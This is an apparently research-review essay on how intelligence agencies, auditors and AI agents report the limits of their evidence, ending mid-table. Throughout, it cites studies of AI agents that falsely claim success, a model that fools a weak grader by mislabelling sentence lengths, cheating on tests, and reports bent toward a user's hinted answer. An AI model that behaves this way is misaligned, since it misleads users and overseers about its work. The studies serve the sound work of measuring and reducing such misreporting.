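The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which writes assessments for British ministers, took responsibility for a dossier on Iraq that the government published on 24 September 2002. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a review of the intelligence. His committee's July 2004 report printed extracts from the JIC's secret assessments beside the dossier.

In March 2002, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". In August it wrote that it knew little about Iraq's chemical and biological work since late 1998, and in September that intelligence "remains limited". The government's dossier acknowledged that intelligence "cannot tell us about everything", but promised "a fuller picture of Iraqi plans and capabilities". It also explained that the need to protect sources limited the detail the government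 could publish. The Butler review thought readers might infer from this that stronger evidence lay behind the judgments, which in fact went to the outer limits of the available intelligence. A general disclaimer can therefore make a report more persuasive. An agent that writes "I can't show all my sources here" when it has only one source similarly suggests that it has more evidence than it does.

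The JIC's own layout contributed to the problem, because all three assessments gave the warnings in the body of the text and not in the key judgements. Experienced officials would have found them there, but readers of the dossier had no such text to consult. According to PBS (2004), Butler told reporters that leaving out the warnings was "a serious failing", though his committee had found no evidence of deliberate distortion. The committee also found that the claim about weapons ready within 45 minutes was unclear and should not have appeared in that form.

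The remedy was to change the page layout. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, Sir John Scarlett, who had chaired the JIC in 2002, told a later inquiry that since the Butler report, the page with the key judgements has always had a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence.

### When language models retell findings

A language model can broaden a claim when summarising it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They counted a summary as broader if it turned a result about particular people into a claim about a whole group, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. In one trial, a diabetes drug controlled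 blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two specified doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. One model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim of this kind. The table shows how many more of the summaries did.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
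|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made most of these models worse, and the researchers can only speculate about why. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same full articles for a medical newsletter.

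The researchers tested the newest of the ten models in March 2025, so the table doesn't show how current models behave. The measure is also strict. It counts a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as a broader claim, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. But tense can matter a great deal in an agent's report. If an agent writes "all tests pass" instead of "all 212 tests passed on Tuesday's version", it extends the result to whatever version the user has now.

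Newer work suggests the problem persists but doesn't measure it in the same way. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how scientists, laypeople and more recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, interpret unqualified claims such as "the drug reduces pain". It warns that chatbots may summarise findings in terms that the scientists who produced them would find too broad. It also notes that DeepSeek-V3.1 often cited related findings to support its ratings, which may sometimes be a good reason to accept a broad claim.

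Some abstracts state findings less cautiously than the papers they summarize. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study used one model and a few journals from a single publisher. An agent stopped by a paywall often has only the abstract, so it should tell the user that it hasn't read the rest.

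### Notes passed from agent to agent

Long tasks add a risk because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the agent nears that limit, it writes a *handoff summary* and continues from it or passes it to another agent. The next summary is usually a summary of the previous one.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, used 56 small text games with hidden rules to measure how much is lost when agents hand work over through short notes. In each game, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, while a chain of eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. All six models tested learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain did about as well as the single agent had done after two and a half to four rounds.

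Liu then separated the causes. In one variant, each new agent received the full record of the earlier rounds. In another, it received only a 300-character note, whose writer could read the full record. The table shows the losses on a five-point scale for each model's ten worst games.

| Source of the loss | gpt-6-astra | gpt-6.1-sol | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the agent | −0.49 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
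| Shortening the record once | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Summarising earlier summaries | 1.08 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Total | 1.31 | 2.59 | 2.03 |
| Share from summarising summaries | 82% | 70% | 40% |

In the games with the largest losses, most of the two stronger models' loss came from summarising summaries, and writing each note from the record removed that part. These games exaggerate the usual benefit. Over all 56 games, gpt-6.1-sol regained 0.39 of the 0.64 points it had lost.

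Changing the instructions to the writer made little difference. On its ten worst games, gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.65 when simply asked for a note and 1.57 when it had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Raising the note's length limit to 1,500 characters increased the score to 3.83. Liu's explanation is that an agent leaves out observations it doesn't yet understand, so the next agent can't combine them with its own.

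The games tested whether agents passed on rules, not limitations. The result probably carries over to some limitations better than others. An agent knows that it couldn't open a folder and can write that down. It may not mention that two suppliers' invoices have the same bank account number, because the match doesn't seem important until a later agent finds a third supplier with the same number. A list of open questions might still help a human reader, even though it didn't improve the scores.

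A handoff can also add false statements. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on office and coding tasks, with an exact record of what each agent was allowed to do. On new tasks, 1.2 per cent of Qwen3-8B's handoff summaries and 2.4 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's contained a restriction that the record did not support. False permissions appeared in 0.1 and 1.3 per cent, respectively. These figures are probably too low, because the AI readers that checked the summaries saw only those that a program had flagged.

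Many of the errors involved leaving out qualifications to a claim. In one case, Ben Mehta approved a change and then withdrew his approval, but the summary reported only a conditional approval. In another, the system rejected a request to publish to a wrongly named destination, and the agent wrote that publishing needed approval. The Defense Intelligence Agency made a similar mistake in 2002, when it issued a warning about a fabricator without attaching it to his report.

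To test whether the false sentences mattered, Chu restarted the next agent from the same point with those sentences replaced by filler. Without the false permissions, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and in a later set from 17 to 11 in 48. Chu decided to pool the first set only after seeing the results, so the size of the effect is uncertain. For the false restrictions, the test planned in advance found no significant effect. The agent asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the unedited summary and 119 with the filler.

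Rewording one line of the agents' general instructions worked better. The original line, "Some actions need approval", didn't specify which actions. Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where such requirements come from. On new tasks, the share of summaries with false restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent, and agents requested the approvals they needed about as often as before.

### Choices for an agent's report

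The easiest measure is to put the exception in the sentence that states the conclusion, preferably at the start: "Except possibly for the 4 in the encrypted refunds folder, all 60 payment functions check who is calling." If software cuts off the end of this sentence, the user still sees the warning. However, the sentence is harder to read and has room for only one or two exceptions, so the agent has to choose the material ones.

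Auditors have long used this method, but none of these studies tested it on agents' reports. A limitation attached this way is more likely to survive copying than rewriting. The white paper's drafters deleted the admission that the agencies had "little specific information", even though it was in the same sentence as the stockpile figure. The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested also dropped limits that were part of the original sentence.

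The agent can also put the limitation in a separate field that software reads, so that it isn't lost when the text is rewritten. For the payment functions, the field could contain the type of conclusion (qualified), the exception (4 functions in the refunds folder), the cause (no key) and the possible effect (anyone may be able to issue a refund). A program can copy the field unchanged at each handoff and withhold the green tick if the field is missing.

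Somebody has to build and maintain this software. The field can contradict the text, and anyone who copies only the text loses it. The field can also go out of date, so an agent that later gets the key and checks the folder has to remove the exception.

None of these studies tested such a field for missing evidence, and the results for similar fields are mixed. When Chu planted a false approval in a summary, adding the true permissions to the summary only partly overrode it. Chu also cites a study in which labels showing who had authorised an instruction sharply reduced unauthorised actions. But in tests by Yang and colleagues, a "low" reliability label barely changed how often models adopted false search results. Having a program enforce the field is therefore safer than relying on the next model to act on it.

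Of the three measures, only writing every summary from the record has been tested directly, and only in Liu's games. He says the record just takes up storage, because the agent doing the task doesn't have to keep it in view. But whoever writes the summary still has to read the whole record, which takes longer as the record grows and eventually can't be done in one pass. If the operator can't keep the record, Liu recommends a longer summary.

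## Incentives to hide limits or to disclaim too much

An auditor who knows how to word a limitation may still have reasons to leave it out, because the company he would be criticising pays his fee and can replace him. An AI agent earns no fee, but its training may have rewarded reports that look complete. Reporters can also disclaim too much. If nothing happens when a reporter declines to give a conclusion, everyone involved can get used to it.

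### When the client can change the auditor

Accountants call it *opinion shopping* when a company replaces its auditor to avoid an unfavourable opinion. Managers have a clear motive to do this, because such an opinion can lower the share price, make it harder to raise money and reduce their own pay. But several US studies concluded that the tactic didn't work, because new auditors' first opinions were generally no more favourable than their predecessors' last ones.

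Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, used British data to estimate the opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors. The estimates drew on companies that kept their auditors as well as those that changed them. Comparing only the opinions before and after a switch can miss the benefit of switching. Suppose a struggling company has an 80 per cent chance of an unfavourable opinion from its current auditor and a 60 per cent chance from a new one. If it switches, it will probably still get an unfavourable opinion, even though it has cut its risk by 20 percentage points. By Lennox's measure, opinion shopping strongly predicted auditor changes.

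Lennox (2002, *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*) applied the method to US companies that dismissed their auditors between 1996 and 1998, and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 per cent of the dismissals. Those dismissals came later in the reporting period than others. The companies may have waited to see what opinion they would get, or may have wanted to leave the new auditor less time to find problems. Audit committees, the board members who oversee the audit, were more likely to disapprove of such dismissals. Independent members were then more likely to leave the committees that had disapproved, though the data don't show whether they resigned in protest or managers pushed them out.

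The 17 per cent comes from a statistical model and predates the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put audit committees in charge of hiring auditors at listed companies. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* reports on later research that still found opinion shopping among more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain succeeded in opinion shopping by changing audit firms, but found no evidence that they succeeded by changing partners within a firm.

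Someone who dislikes an agent's qualified answer can run the agent again, or try another model, until they get a report of success. This takes minutes and leaves no public trace. A US listed company, by contrast, must promptly disclose a change of auditor, along with any disagreements or modified opinions in the previous two years, and the outgoing auditor notifies the SEC separately. An operator could similarly keep the report from every run and state the number of runs beside the chosen report.

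### Companies that failed without a warning

Auditors have to warn readers when there is serious doubt about whether a company can stay in business. This *going-concern* warning usually accompanies a clean opinion, since the accounts of a company close to bankruptcy can still be accurate.

The Audit Reform Lab at the University of Sheffield studied the 250 largest listed British companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022. In three-quarters of cases, the last audit report before the collapse did not warn that the company might fail. KPMG had warned in 38 per cent of its cases, Deloitte in 36, PwC in 23, EY in 20 and other firms in 17. The lab's *Audit failure in the UK energy supply industry* found warnings in the final accounts of only 2 out of 15 failed suppliers. ICAEW replied that the larger study had neglected the part played by company directors and by the government, which had withdrawn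 planned reforms. These criticisms may be fair, but they do not explain why the warnings were missing.

American auditors seem to do somewhat better. According to *There's No Place Like Home*, a study of auditors' decisions, research has repeatedly found that warnings preceded about half of US bankruptcies.

A missing warning doesn't prove that the auditor hid something, because a sound company can fail after a sudden shock. Studies that start from failed companies also leave out warnings about companies that survived. *Are going concern issues disclosed in audit reports* instead started from 2,921 first-time warnings issued in the United States between 1999 and 2015, and found that 16.8 per cent of the companies went bankrupt within a year. The other warnings weren't necessarily mistaken. If an auditor warns about 100 companies that each have a 20 per cent chance of failing, about 80 will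 survive even though every warning was justified.

Auditors also fear that warning of a company's possible failure will help cause it, because lenders may withdraw credit and customers may go elsewhere. *Going-concern judgments* tested this fear in a laboratory game between auditors and clients. When a warning could harm the client, auditors gave fewer warnings and clients switched auditors more often. *Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect* examined the same problem in Belgium, where companies must engage an audit firm for three years, so a client's threat to switch auditors is most credible in the third year.

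Auditors warn about companies that are already weak, so it is hard to measure how many failures their warnings cause. Suppose warnings raise the chance of failure from 20 to 25 per cent. Among 100 companies, they would cause five extra failures, but they would also give notice to the lenders and suppliers of the 20 companies that would have failed anyway. Auditors hear from angry clients and seldom meet the suppliers, so they have an incentive to stay silent even when a warning does more good than harm.

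### Liability, licences and refused accounts

Investors can sue auditors who carelessly give clean opinions, and regulators can fine them. The Audit Reform Lab doubts that the fines have much effect. Between 2015 and 2022 they averaged 0.16 per cent of revenue and 0.85 per cent of profits at Britain's four largest firms, and the firms' legal form limits the partners' personal liability. These figures exclude the cost of lawsuits. But penalties of any kind work poorly where the rules leave room for judgment. Geiger and Raghunandan studied audit reports on bankrupt US companies and found fewer warnings for those with little financial stress, where auditors had more leeway.

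Losing a licence is a bigger threat. US states license accountants, and the PCAOB can bar a firm from auditing listed companies. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, stopped auditing listed companies in 2002 after a court convicted it of obstructing the investigation into its client Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then little of the firm was left.

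Fines and licences put pressure on the auditor. The SEC also puts pressure on the client, by refusing a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has qualified or disclaimed his opinion because of a scope limitation. The company then counts as not having filed audited accounts, which can stop it selling new shares to the public and endanger its listing. Managers who keep the auditor out of a warehouse, for example, therefore mainly harm their own company. But an auditor with one modest gap in the evidence can't settle for a qualified opinion, so he may be tempted to decide that the evidence was sufficient.

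Software applies a similar rule to agents when it withholds the green tick because the limitations field is missing. It should accept both "none" and honest qualifications, or agents will face the same temptation.

### Disclaimers that become routine

The US Defense Department has had a full audit every year since 2018. *DOD Financial Management* (Khan, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, records a disclaimer of opinion for each year from 2018 to 2025. The department failed its ninth straight audit in November 2026, according to *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (The Straits Times, 2026).

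Officials now present this calmly. HSToday's *DoD Completes Seventh Consecutive Financial Audit With Mixed Results* reports that in 2024 the department's finance chief called the disclaimer "expected" and said the department had "turned a corner". U.S. Army's *Army Audit shows measurable progress and forward momentum* (2026) mentions the Army's latest disclaimer at the end of a sentence about its progress. A listed company could not carry on like this, but the department can because Congress continues to fund it. The president has asked for $1.5 trillion for 2027, 44 per cent more than the year before.

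Parts of the department have made progress. It says that 14 of its 25 separately audited units passed in 2026, up from 11, and that they hold 56 per cent of its assets. But Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026), which gives the department's own account, explains that the asset figure includes opinions expected in January and February 2027. An agent would make the same mistake if it counted tests it expected to pass without saying so beside the number.

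The audits are useful even without an opinion. Khan reports that they helped the department find more than $16 billion of assets and inventory that it had not been tracking. In 2024 the inspector general also identified 17 weaknesses, such as outdated computer systems and poor records for the F-35 fighter programme, that each prevented auditors from doing enough work to reach a conclusion. By the end of the 2025 financial year, the department had resolved one of them.

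The law requires a clean opinion for 2028. To meet that deadline, the department now plans to prove the large balances by hand, with help from AI, and to leave many of the underlying faults for at least two years. The Marine Corps has earned clean opinions in much this way since 2023, though one audit took more than 70 site visits and tests of about 26 million assets. Khan warns that the deadline could create "pressure to cut corners". If the department passes in 2028 through enormous manual effort, it might have to repeat that effort every year, because its systems would still be unreliable.

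The department's disclaimers also affect the accounts of the US government as a whole. The department holds about 82 per cent of the government's physical assets, and the state of its accounts is one of three main obstacles that have kept the GAO from giving an opinion on the consolidated accounts for any year since 1997.

By September 2023, auditors in England had fallen behind on 918 opinions on the accounts of councils and other local bodies. The government responded with statutory "backstop" dates, by which each body must publish its accounts with whatever opinion the auditor can give. The first, 13 December 2024, covered all years up to 2022/23, and the second, 28 February 2025, covered 2023/24. Auditors who ran out of time before these dates disclaimed hundreds of opinions.

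The effects extend to national accounts and to later years' audits. In November 2024 the head of the National Audit Office disclaimed an opinion on the accounts of the whole UK public sector for 2022/23. Of 426 English local authorities, 187 had supplied no data and 196 only unaudited data. A disclaimer for one year also leaves the next year's auditor without reliable opening balances, so clean opinions may take several years to return.

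The heading "Disclaimer of Opinion" means something different in the two countries. The Pentagon receives one because its records are inadequate, but an English council may receive one despite excellent records because nobody had time to check them. A label such as NO CONCLUSION on an agent's report is just as ambiguous unless the report gives the cause. An operator who counts these labels by cause can see whether to allow more time, repair a tool or stop assigning a certain kind of task.

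### What training rewards

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each attempt and the model becomes more likely to produce whatever scores well. If the grader can't see everything the agent did, the agent may score better by falsely claiming to have finished the task than by admitting that it didn't.

Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a report it accepts as complete, 0.4 points to a report that admits unfinished work, and nothing to a report it catches falsely claiming to be complete. If the grader catches 30 per cent of false claims, an agent that hides unfinished work averages 0.7 points, while one that admits it gets 0.4. Admitting it scores higher only if the grader catches more than 60 per cent of false claims or, at the 30 per cent rate, deducts more than a full point for each one it catches. Auditors make a similar calculation when they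 weigh losing a client against the chance of a fine.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) attributes some false answers to incentives, since certain training data reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty. Incentives can't explain every false report, because an agent that has lost track of which files it opened could claim to have read them all without any reward for doing so.

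### Confessions

OpenAI's method rewards a model's honesty about its answer separately from the answer itself. After the model gives its main answer, a system message asks for a second output, called a confession, in which the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult choices. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a task loses no reward by admitting it.

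In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model that fools the grader of its main task might not fool the grader of its confession. Suppose the model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming problem honestly and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the tests. Cheating then earns more reward on the main task. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but the truth is easy to tell and check because the model can point to the trick it used. If the grader accepts true confessions more than half the time, an honest confession earns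 more reward than a lie.

An experiment supported this. OpenAI trained a model on tasks like the letter, using the same weak grader for its answers and its confessions. The model learned to deceive the grader in its answers, but it also learned to confess nearly every time it had broken the rules.

OpenAI then tested a trained version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. The average probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4 per cent. As worded, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. If the model had broken instructions in half of the cases, for instance, it would have left 8.8 per cent of its violations unconfessed. The tasks were meant to provoke misbehaviour in the model's answers, which is different from provoking lies about those answers afterwards.

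Most of the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty can't fix this, because a model can't confess to an error it hasn't noticed. For example, an agent that mistakes a truncated list for the complete one would honestly report no error. Barak and colleagues add that a confession's fixed structure may leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

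A confession also comes too late to correct the main answer. For users to benefit, the operator has to put the admissions in the report they read. That could undermine the method, because users may rate reports with admissions poorly. If those ratings are used in later training, the model will again be penalized for honesty. OpenAI described the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

### Reports under pressure from the user

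Users can push an agent towards a false report just by making clear which result they want. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models invented data on hospital prices before and after a merger, with a true average increase of about 4.2 per cent built in by the end of the period. Using the same data each time, some prompts asked the model to determine the effect, and others began "I want to show that" prices had risen, or had not.

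When the user wanted to show no increase, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects than under the neutral prompt, where they were among the most accurate models. The link between accuracy and compliance may be partly an effect of the measurement, because a weak model that finds no increase under the neutral prompt has no increase to reduce. All of the models are also about a year old or more. Still, choosing the most accurate model would not have protected a user from getting the answer they hinted at.

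Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, studied how models respond to pressure after a tool has visibly failed. They wrote 100 tasks in which, for example, an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. A fifth of the tasks were neutral. In the others, the user expected a particular answer, was in a hurry, demanded a choice between options, or wanted the failure concealed. Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people scored all 3,600 answers.

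The first set asked only for an accurate and helpful answer. The second also prohibited unsupported claims and required the model to disclose the limitation. The third, which the researchers call an evidence contract, required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| | Ordinary instructions | Told to be transparent | Four required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed a success that the evidence did not support | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
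| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Gave a useful answer | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The fields worked more consistently than the plain instruction. With the instruction alone, the false success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 20.5 per cent for Nemotron Super 3, whereas with the fields no model exceeded 2 per cent. Sethi and colleagues similarly found that a one-line status field did better than general advice to verify. However, the wording and the format changed together, so the test doesn't show which mattered.

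Under ordinary instructions, the three models tested first produced false successes in 85 per cent of forced-choice answers, but in almost none of the answers where the user was neutral, in a hurry or expected a particular result. Forced choices made up a fifth of the tasks but about 60 per cent of these models' false successes. The comparison is rough because each kind of pressure was tested on different tasks, but it suggests that offering "can't tell" as a third option is an easy precaution when asking an agent a yes-or-no question.

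### Admissions and the record

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the harder job of building other agents to a customer's written requirements. When the builders started from nothing, the agents they built scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on cases the builders had not seen.

The researchers compared the builders' final reports with the logs, the delivered files and the feedback the builders had received. These records contradicted claims that the work was complete in 6 of 42 reports on newly created agents and 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve existing ones. They did not contradict any report in which a builder admitted partial failure.

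Nine cases are weak evidence that a report admitting a limit is reliable in its other claims. The pattern also arises partly because a log can disprove "everything works" much more easily than "two features are unfinished". The other 52 reports may have been inaccurate about quality too, since a builder that saw only two example cases could honestly report success and still deliver an agent that failed on the rest. But some agents evidently could tell when their work was incomplete, which counts against excusing overclaims on the grounds that agents can't tell.

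### No independence and no liability

Auditors are not allowed to audit their own work, and they can lose money and their careers over a false opinion. An agent that reports on its own work lacks that independence and has nothing comparable to lose. On this view, borrowing the auditor's wording makes the agent's report seem more authoritative than it is.

An agent's lack of independence is not a reason to leave its limitations out of a report. Auditors require a company's management to disclose what it knows, even though management isn't independent either.

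Liability for an agent's false report falls on the people who deploy the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website's chatbot had given a passenger. A company that has to pay for a false report has reason to change the agent's training, instructions or permissions. This influences the agent more slowly than fear of losing a licence influences an auditor, and only if someone discovers the error. An operator therefore gets more from checking a random sample of reports than from threatening the agent with consequences in its prompt.

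### Hedging everything

If admitting limits earns a reward, an agent could learn to attach a warning to every report. Suppose 10 reports in 100 have a serious gap. An agent that puts the same warning on all 100 never misses a gap, but 90 of its warnings are false alarms, and users will soon stop reading the warnings.

The evidence is mildly reassuring. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, answers became more useful as they became more honest. But a tool had failed in every task, so an agent that always reported a failure would have looked perfect. The study by Sethi and colleagues had the same gap. Barak and colleagues did include cases where the model had behaved well. In most of these, the model correctly said it had behaved well or didn't mention the matter, and training it to confess changed this very little. But Yang and colleagues' instruction to compare tool results with existing knowledge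 also made models reject some correct results.

One possible remedy is to score admissions for accuracy, as OpenAI's grader does with confessions, because a false admission is inaccurate too. Developers can do this by including tasks with no missing evidence and marking down agents that report a gap anyway. Requiring agents to name the cause and possible effect of every limitation also helps, because a specific false alarm is easier to catch than a vague one.

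### Disclosure as permission to do less

Disclosing a bias can also make people feel freer to act on it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed this with an experiment in their 2005 paper, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when they did not have to disclose this incentive, and about $24 when they did. The estimators discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not enough, so their estimates were less accurate than without the disclosure.

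The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected listeners to discount their advice, or because they felt that listeners they had warned had only themselves to blame. Disclosing a conflict of interest is different from disclosing unread files, but an agent could learn a similar habit if a grader scores work with a disclosed gap no lower than finished work. In the research tasks that Fei and colleagues studied, agents often identified a serious flaw in their own work and delivered the work anyway, though there is no evidence that they did so because they could disclose the flaw.

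A developer can test whether requiring a limitations section leads agents to read less of the material by giving them the same tasks with and without the requirement. If they do read less, the grader should credit a limitation only when the run record shows that the agent tried to get the missing evidence.

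## Checking a report against the record of the work

A run record protects the reader only if someone compares the report with it. Audit firms and intelligence agencies employ people to do this, and their checks have known weaknesses. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents' reports don't match the record and how well a program can make the comparison.

### Working papers and inspections

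Auditors record their work in a file called the working papers. Under the PCAOB's documentation standard, an experienced auditor who took no part in the audit must be able to tell from the file what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also identify who did each piece of work and who reviewed it. If a procedure is missing from the file, the auditor's word that he carried it out is not enough. He must also keep information that contradicts his conclusion on any significant matter. For an agent, this would mean keeping the failed test runs as well as the one that passed.

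The audit team has to close the file soon after it issues the report. In 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule that cuts the time allowed from 45 days to 14. Once the file is closed, nobody may remove anything, and anyone who adds a document must record the date, their name and the reason.

A partner from outside the audit team reviews the team's main judgments, and the firm can't issue its opinion until this partner approves it. Because reviewers don't repeat the audit, they rely heavily on what the team put in the file.

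Inspectors from the PCAOB later read a selection of files at each firm. In their 2024 inspections, they found that auditors had issued an opinion without enough evidence in 39 per cent of the audits they reviewed, down from 46 per cent in 2023. At the four largest firms the share fell from 26 to 20 per cent. Such a finding means that the auditors' work didn't support their opinion, though the accounts may still have been correct.

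These percentages don't describe US audits in general, because inspectors choose most audits for their risk and then concentrate on the hardest parts of each. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits and inspectors pick the 50 that look riskiest. If they find 20 of those deficient, the rate among inspected audits is 40 per cent. The rate for the whole firm could be anywhere from 2 to 97 per cent, because the inspectors didn't check the other 950.

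Inspection also depends on surprise. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of them used the lists to go back over the working papers before the inspectors arrived.

To estimate how often agents' reports are wrong, the person running the agents should check a random sample, drawn after the agents have delivered their reports. To find as many faults as possible, that person should check the riskiest reports. Any summary should list the two results separately.

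### Grading intelligence reports

ODNI evaluators also use the nine tradecraft standards in Directive 203 to mark finished reports. They give a report 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) or 3 (excellent) on eight of the standards, with written comments. Two evaluators agree on the marks and a third checks them. The right-hand column adapts each standard to an agent's report on the closed chemical plant.

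| Standard | What a checker could ask about an agent's report |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources, data and methods | Can the reader tell that five articles go back to one? |
| Express and explain uncertainty | Is there a likelihood, with a reason for any doubt? |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Can the reader tell the grid figures from the agent's reading of them? |
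| Analyse alternatives | Did the agent consider that the plant might have closed only for repairs? |
| Be relevant to the reader and address implications | Does the answer help a buyer who needs another supplier? |
| Argue clearly and logically | Does the conclusion follow from the evidence? |
| Explain changes from earlier judgments | If last week's answer was different, can the reader see why? |
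| Make accurate judgments | Is the forecast precise enough for someone to check it later? |
| Use visual information where it helps | Would a chart of power demand be clearer than a paragraph? |

The scheme has several faults. Some standards combine separate tasks, so an analyst who describes the sources carefully but never mentions the method gets one mark for both. Others overlap, since weighing alternatives is part of arguing well. In research trials, individual raters often disagreed, but combining three independent ratings gave reasonably consistent results. Nobody has published a test on real classified reports. Some of the raters thought the scheme encouraged box-ticking. A tired evaluator can reward a report for labelling some sentences as assumptions without checking whether it labelled the right ones.

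Adding up the marks would make things worse, because a report with a zero for logic and top marks elsewhere would score 21 out of 24, while one that was good throughout would score 16. The total leaves out the accuracy standard, which gets a label instead of a number. A minimum mark for logic would prevent this. An operator who scores agents' reports could similarly fail any report with a false claim about the work, however well it did otherwise.

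Evaluators need to understand the subject almost as well as the analyst did, because they have to work out the assumptions themselves before they can judge whether the analyst stated the right ones. Looking for specific errors takes less effort than confirming each thing the report did well, but the analyst learns less from it.

Marking covers only reports, but analysts can take complaints about how colleagues or managers treated the evidence to an ombudsman at ODNI, who may counsel them, mediate or open an inquiry. In January 2021 the ombudsman told the Senate Intelligence Committee that analysts working on Russia and on China had applied different standards to foreign influence in the 2020 election, so similar behaviour could get different labels. A reviewer who read only one of the two sets of reports would probably have missed this. Operators who run many agents can check for inconsistent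 standards by giving several of them the same evidence and comparing their reports.

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) turns the nine standards into a scorecard for AI systems, with the same marks from 0 to 3. A system that summarises documents might earn a "good" for separating information from judgments if it stated how many reports a summary came from and linked to them. It would score poorly on considering alternatives if it offered only one summary of unclear material. The three worked examples are hypothetical, so they don't show whether high-scoring systems deserve more trust. The scorecard also rates a system's output and documentation in general, and a well-designed system can still produce a false report.

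### False claims in coding agents' reports

Programmers often discover a coding agent's false claims when the software fails. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58 per cent of these, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early.

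The share of misreporting episodes rose between February 2025 and April 2026, although developers' objections of all kinds became less frequent. The rise may partly reflect a change in the mix of sessions. Misreporting was more common in agents run from the command line (26.66 per cent) than in those built into a code editor (20.36 per cent), and command-line sessions became a larger part of the data over time. The increase was not statistically significant within either group. Where the log showed that a problem had been resolved, the agent had corrected itself unprompted in only 3 per cent of cases.

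This study could count only the false claims that a developer noticed and complained about. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026; not the team that gave agents false tool results) also checked reports that nobody had questioned. The researchers drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, and got 435 work reports. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result.

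Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24 per cent). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The true share could be higher, because the researchers left a claim unresolved when they couldn't settle it from the records. The result isn't directly comparable with the 35.9 per cent of OverclaimBench runs in which the agent falsely claimed a full review, because Yang and colleagues counted any false claim about the work, including a miscounted list.

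To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers used a different set of reports, in which the agent had admitted an error after a user challenged it. They could classify 339 claims from 258 of these cases, and found eleven types, with some claims belonging to more than one.

| What was wrong | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
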